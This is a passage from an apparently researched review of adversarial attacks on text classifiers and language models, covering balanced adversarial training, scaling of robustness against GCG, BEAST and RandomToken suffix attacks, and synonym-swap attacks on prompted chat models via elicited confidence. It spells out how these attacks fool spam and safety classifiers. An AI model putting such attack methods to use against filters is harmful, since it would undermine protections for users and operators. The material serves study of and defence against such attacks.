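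The difference between 15 and 41 false alarms is too large for the choice of test messages to explain, but it comes from only one trained model of each kind. It doesn't show whether the adversarially trained filter is worse at every setting. A developer could raise the score at which that filter flags a message until false alarms fell back to 0.30%, then measure how much more spam got through, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

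### Missing a real change in meaning

A classifier that learns to ignore harmless word changes may also ignore changes that matter. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of altered text. For a text x that the classifier f labels correctly, let O(x) be the correct label.

- A fickle example x′ has f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x). The classifier changes its answer when it shouldn't.
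- An obstinate example x′ has f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x). The classifier keeps its answer when it should change it.

Most research calls fickle examples adversarial examples, and ordinary robustness tests count only these. A classifier that gave every text the same label would have no fickle examples.

One of the paper's obstinate examples comes from a pair of questions that both ask for the difference between analog and digital systems. BERT correctly called them duplicates. It still called them duplicates, with 97.6% confidence, after "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them.

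Chen and colleagues mainly tested classifiers on two tasks in which one word can easily change the answer. In MNLI, the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The synonym attack could replace any number of words with close neighbours from GloVe. The antonym attack could replace only one word, with an opposite from WordNet. The researchers excluded pairs from the antonym attack if an antonym probably wouldn't change their label, such as questions that were already different.

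They trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms. The table shows BERT's results, including those for their remedy, BAT.

| Training method | MNLI: clean accuracy | MNLI: synonym attack success | MNLI: antonym attack success | QQP: clean accuracy | QQP: synonym attack success | QQP: antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
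| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% | 90.7% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| BAT, pairwise | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% | 90.3% | 16.0% | 22.5% |
| BAT, triplet | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% | 90.8% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER cut the synonym attack's success rate by more than two thirds on both tasks, but the antonym attack's success rate rose by five or six percentage points. With RoBERTa on MNLI, it rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. BERT's clean accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy and resistance to synonyms would not have noticed the new errors.

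A2T didn't have this effect consistently. It left antonym errors almost unchanged on MNLI. On QQP, it lowered them by nearly nine points with BERT and raised them by two with RoBERTa. The evidence for this effect is therefore more about SAFER than about adversarial training in general. The synonym sets may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues took SAFER's synonyms from GloVe, which separates opposites less well than A2T's embedding table, so their classifier may have been trained to treat some antonyms as synonyms. A2T also gave less protection against synonym substitutions, so it may have changed the classifier less.

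Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between distance and meaning. In the network's internal vectors, a harmless synonym swap may move a text further than an antonym swap does. Suppose a synonym swap moves a text by 0.3 and an antonym swap by 0.2. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere within 0.3 of the original handles the synonym correctly but wrongly keeps the same answer for the antonym. Training with smaller batches further reduced synonym errors and further increased antonym errors.

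The researchers tested negation by adding or removing a "not", for example by changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". As SAFER training reduced synonym errors, negation errors increased on QQP but did not change significantly on MNLI.

The antonym figures probably include some cases that aren't errors. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a premise calls the weather great and proposes going out. Changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether it follows that someone proposed outdoor activities. They judged that antonyms change the meaning most of the time, but didn't report how often readers agreed that the label had changed.

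#### Balanced adversarial training

The remedy, balanced adversarial training (BAT), pulls each text's vector towards that of a version with synonyms and pushes it away from that of a version with an antonym. Like SAFER, it picks the replacements at random and doesn't search for the ones that fool the classifier. The triplet version adds a multiple of this term to the ordinary loss:

max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant)).

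Here d is the distance in the network between two texts, x_syn and x_ant are the versions with synonyms and with an antonym, and m is a margin, which Chen and colleagues set to 1. If the synonym version is 0.3 from the original and the antonym version is 0.2 from it, the term is 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.1. If training moves the synonym version to 0.1 and the antonym version to 0.8, the term falls to 0.3. The pairwise version of BAT uses the same two distances but adjusts each separately.

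Triplet BAT cut the antonym attack's success rate against BERT from 57.5% to 34.3% on MNLI and from 44.9% to 16.2% on QQP, with no loss of clean accuracy. But it protected less well against the synonym attack, which succeeded 25.7% of the time on MNLI, compared with 10.6% after SAFER training.

BAT had an advantage in these tests because it trained on antonyms from the same source as the attack. Chen and colleagues report no test of BAT on negation, so it may have learned particular pairs of opposites without getting better at noticing reversed meanings in general. They also tested toxic comment detection, which uses single texts instead of pairs. Adding toxic words succeeded almost 100% of the time, so the test could not show whether training made the classifier more vulnerable to this attack. They did not test sentiment or topic classifiers, which most research on word-level attacks uses.

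## Do larger models and more computing power help?

More adversarial training usually makes a classifier harder to attack, but larger models aren't reliably more robust without it. The main evidence comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which studied attacks that append tokens (words or word pieces) to a text. These attacks leave the original words in place, so the results apply to word replacement only by analogy.

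Howe and colleagues turned two families of language models into classifiers. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. The standard BERT has about 110 million. They fine-tuned Pythia on six tasks with two possible answers each:

- Spam: is an email spam?
- IMDB: is a film review positive?
- Helpful and Harmless: in which of two conversations is the chatbot more helpful, or more harmless?
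- PasswordMatch: are two passwords the same?
- WordLength: which of two words is longer?

They used only the first four tasks for Qwen2.5.

The main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), appends ten arbitrary tokens and improves them over many iterations. Each iteration uses the gradient to find promising replacements, tests a batch of 128 candidates and keeps the best. One attack on a legitimate work email appended a string that began "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". A second attack, BEAST, builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time and needs no gradients. The simplest attack, RandomToken, tries random strings until one works.

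### Size without adversarial training

On IMDB, ten iterations of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost 100% of the reviews it had classified correctly, but fooled the largest on less than 20%. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful.

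Size helped more consistently when Howe and colleagues attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5 to make them answer harmful questions. Each larger model was more robust than the one before. The researchers attribute this to the safety training these versions had already received.

Giving the attacker more computation had a steadier effect than making the model larger. To describe it, they use the equation

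ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ κᵃ,

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computation spent on the attack, and a and b are constants for each model and task. The left side is the odds of success. If a were 0.5, four times as much computation would double the odds. An attack with a 20% success rate, or odds of 0.25, would then reach odds of 0.5, which is a success rate of 33%.

Larger models usually had a smaller a, so extra computation helped the attacker less. There were exceptions, such as BEAST on Spam, where a tended to be larger for larger Pythia models.

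### Fewer examples, more computation

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in repeated rounds. In each round, they attacked the current classifier to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts, some clean and some from the pool. From the fourth round on, 800 of the 1,000 were attacked texts, with preference given to recent examples and those that still caused a high loss.

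After five rounds of adversarial training, GCG's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of all sizes. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, so they were more sample-efficient. One reason is that they often started out more robust. Training then improved large and small models at similar rates, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

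The training schedule may also have favoured the larger models, because the largest Pythia model had trained on stronger attacks than the smallest after the same number of rounds. GCG ran for more iterations as training progressed, rising from 8 to 64 by the last round, but the largest model had only five rounds and the smallest had 60. By the published formula, GCG ran for 64 iterations in the fifth round for the largest model and about 13 for the smallest.

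Larger models were less compute-efficient, meaning that they needed more computation to reach the same robustness. The cost of processing a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a round for the largest Pythia model costs about 1,500 times as much as a round for the smallest. If the largest model needed 5 rounds and the smallest 60, the largest would still use

1,500 × 5 / 60 = 125

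times as much computation.

This is still little computation compared with pretraining, the language model's initial training on general text. Before adversarial training, GCG could reach a 50% success rate against Pythia on Spam with 0.0001% of the computation used for pretraining. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, an attack of the same strength succeeded less than 10% of the time.

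### Protection against a changed attack

Howe and colleagues also tested whether the protection carried over when the attack changed. The table summarises the results, mainly for Pythia on Spam.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 iterations | GCG, 128 iterations | Models of all sizes kept their protection |
| GCG | BEAST | All sizes improved, roughly in proportion to their gains against GCG |
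| RandomToken | GCG | Success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and by less for large ones |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the beginning | No size gained reliable protection |

Size therefore helped when the position of the added tokens changed slightly, but not when the attack changed from GCG to BEAST. BEAST is also the weaker attack, so that test was relatively easy. Small models benefited more than large ones when training used a weak attack and the test used a strong one. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can learn a simple rule from random strings, while large models have already learned such rules and need more sophisticated examples.

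The advantage of size also depended on the task. When the tokens were placed 90% of the way through the text, the smallest Qwen2.5 model kept its protection on Spam but not on the harder Harmless task. The test with tokens at the beginning used only one training run per model because it took a lot of computing power.

The failure at the beginning of the text suggests that the classifiers partly learned to discount odd tokens near the end. That would help little against word-level attacks, which can change words anywhere.

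### If both sides double their computation

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation GCG needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted both quantities on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot means that

A = c Dˢ,

where A is the attacker's computation per text, D is the computation spent on adversarial training, c is a constant and s is the slope. If the defender doubles D, the attacker must multiply A by 2ˢ to keep the same success rate. At a slope of 1, the attacker has to double A too. At a slope below 1, a smaller increase is enough, so the attacker gains if both sides double their computation.

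Suppose s is 0.5, c is 1, and the defender has used 100 units of compute. The attacker then needs √100 = 10 units per text for a 2% success rate. If the defender doubles its compute to 200 units, the attacker needs √200, or about 14.1. But if the attacker also doubles its compute, to 20 units per text, its success rate rises above 2%. The defender would have to use 400 units to hold that attacker to 2%.

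The slope was below 1 for every model size tested, and it was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. However, the slope compares rates of growth, not total compute. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker uses more compute for every text. In the example, after the defender has used 200 units, attacking 1,000 texts takes about 14,100 units, and only about 20 of the attacks succeed.

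#### Could very large models reverse the advantage?

Each line represents one model size. The lines for larger models show that attacks needed more computing power for the same amount used in defence. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model will eventually take more computing power than defending it. The defender would have to increase both model size and the amount of training, because more training alone only moves a model along its line, which has a slope below 1.

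This is an extrapolation from a limited range. The paper's main plot covers one task, Spam, and the largest adversarially trained models had 11.6 billion parameters for Pythia and 7 billion for Qwen2.5.

Part of the shift can also arise without any gain in robustness. In the example above, suppose a model ten times as large needs the same number of training rounds, and the attacker needs the same number of iterations. Both sides then use ten times as much compute, which is 1,000 units for the defender and 100 for the attacker. On the smaller model's line, a defender using 1,000 units would force the attacker to use only √1,000, or about 32. The larger model's line is therefore higher, although both models withstand the same number of iterations. Dividing both amounts by the model's pretraining compute removes this effect for Pythia, and Howe and colleagues also provide plots scaled this way.

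The computation counted for the defence includes only adversarial training. A defender who moves to a larger model also needs computation to pretrain it, unless someone else has released a suitable model, and more computation to classify each text.

Howe and colleagues point out that GCG generates training examples less efficiently than methods that perturb a model's internal vectors, and that the latter might change the slopes in the defender's favour.

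### More training examples against word replacement

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* provides some direct evidence on word replacement from an experiment with BERT on SST-2. The researchers added one to four adversarial versions of each training text, retrained the classifier, and then attacked it. More versions generally made it more robust, but the improvement levelled off at three or four per text.

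Ivgi and Berant saw a similar limit with random replacements on IMDB, where training on twelve versions of each text protected BERT no better than training on eight. Both experiments generated all the examples in advance, so they don't rule out a benefit from extra computation when training generates new examples against the current classifier, as in Howe and colleagues' work.

### Word replacement on larger fine-tuned classifiers

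No published experiment appears to have tested adversarial training against word replacement on classifiers with billions of parameters. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that researchers developed most defences of this kind for conventional models such as sentence classifiers. In several studies, researchers attacked larger classifiers but did not train them to resist the attacks.

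Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested the widest range of model sizes. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, they fine-tuned T5, OPT and Llama models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. Their gradient-based attack is a version of the one Meng and colleagues used in training. The table gives the attack's success rate for some of the sizes.

| Model | Parameters | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBpedia |
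|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 60 million | 84.9% | 73.0% | 95.9% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| T5 | 770 million | 83.1% | 94.0% | 77.7% | 29.0% | 24.6% |
| T5 | 11 billion | 66.0% | 76.7% | 92.0% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| OPT | 125 million | 23.0% | 15.9% | 21.8% | 25.9% | 27.9% |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 18.6% | 12.9% | 15.5% | 28.3% | 28.0% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 15.0% | 18.5% | 11.6% | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 13.5% | 15.3% | 11.0% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
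| Llama | 13 billion | 13.0% | 15.7% | 11.9% | 17.7% | 26.6% |

Larger T5 models were much more robust on the two topic datasets, AG News and DBpedia. On SST-2 and MRPC, the attack success rate fluctuated as T5 models got larger. OPT's robustness improved more gradually with size, except that its largest model did worse than its smallest on SST-2. The two Llama models differed little.

Two of the figures for the largest T5 model are uncertain. The paper prints an attack success rate of 15.3% on AG News, but the 8.1% in the table is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. On IMDB, the same results appear elsewhere in the paper under Flan-T5, a version of T5 with extra training on instructions, while T5 itself is listed with a success rate of 47.5%. If the second listing is correct, T5 improved more with size on IMDB than the table shows.

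Yang and colleagues conclude that OPT and Llama are more robust than T5 because of their architecture, but other results make this doubtful. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, TextFooler succeeded 95.1% of the time against the smallest OPT model on SST-2, compared with 15.9% in the table. The gradient-based attack may simply have been weak against OPT. On SST-2, it replaced only about 6% of the words for the smallest OPT model, versus 14% for the smallest T5. Belde and colleagues, who set no limit on the number of changed words, found Llama 3 and T5 about equally easy to fool.

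*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* also includes Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, the smallest Qwen2.5 model that Howe and colleagues used. After ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2, it kept 5.7% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 6.3% for the standard BERT and 8.8% for the large BERT. The larger RoBERTa kept more accuracy than the smaller one (10.4% against 5.9%), but the larger DeBERTa kept less than the smaller one (9.9% against 13.0%).

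The paper reports adversarial training only for the standard BERT, and tests no model above one billion parameters. Its own defence, which removes the strongest shared direction from the word vectors of each text, raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 24 points but Qwen2.5's by only about three. A defence that works on BERT may therefore do much less for a newer model.

### Word replacement on prompted models

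Developers can also use a chat model as a classifier by describing the task in a prompt, without fine-tuning. Many commercial models return only text, so an attacker can't read their confidence scores. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, instead prompted the model for its confidence.

The attack first prompts the model for several guesses, then for a confidence level for each, from "lowest" to "highest". It converts these levels to points and uses each category's share of the points as its estimated probability. If "positive" has 60 points and "negative" has 20, the estimated probability of "positive" is 75%. The attack then tries synonyms for up to five randomly chosen words and keeps a synonym if it lowers the estimated probability of the model's current answer.

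In one example, Llama 3 correctly classified a review that called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The attack changed "refreshingly" to "blithely", which raised the estimated probability of "negative" from 13% to 33%. It then changed "look" to "heed", and the probability rose to 78%. The altered review is clumsy but still favourable.

The table shows results for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning.

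| Model | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SST-2 | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 | AG News | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 | StrategyQA | 60.2% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral | SST-2 | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% |
| Mistral | AG News | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| Mistral | StrategyQA | 59.9% | 36.2% | 39.3% |

These success rates are far below TextFooler's against BERT, but they don't show that prompted models are more robust. The attack could change only five words, chose them at random and had only rough estimates of the model's confidence. When Formento and colleagues allowed more words and more synonyms per word, the success rate rose, especially on the longer texts of AG News. Clean accuracy on AG News was about 30 points lower than a fine-tuned BERT's. In their main experiments, they attacked the released models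 and did no adversarial training.

Two other studies tested prompted models against different kinds of attack. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a language model wrote adversarial texts that fooled GPT-4o and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The same texts also fooled models that had played no part in the attack. *PromptRobust* (2023) covers attacks that alter the prompt rather than the text to be classified. Among its Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the larger ones were usually more accurate on unaltered prompts, but a smaller one sometimes did better under attack.
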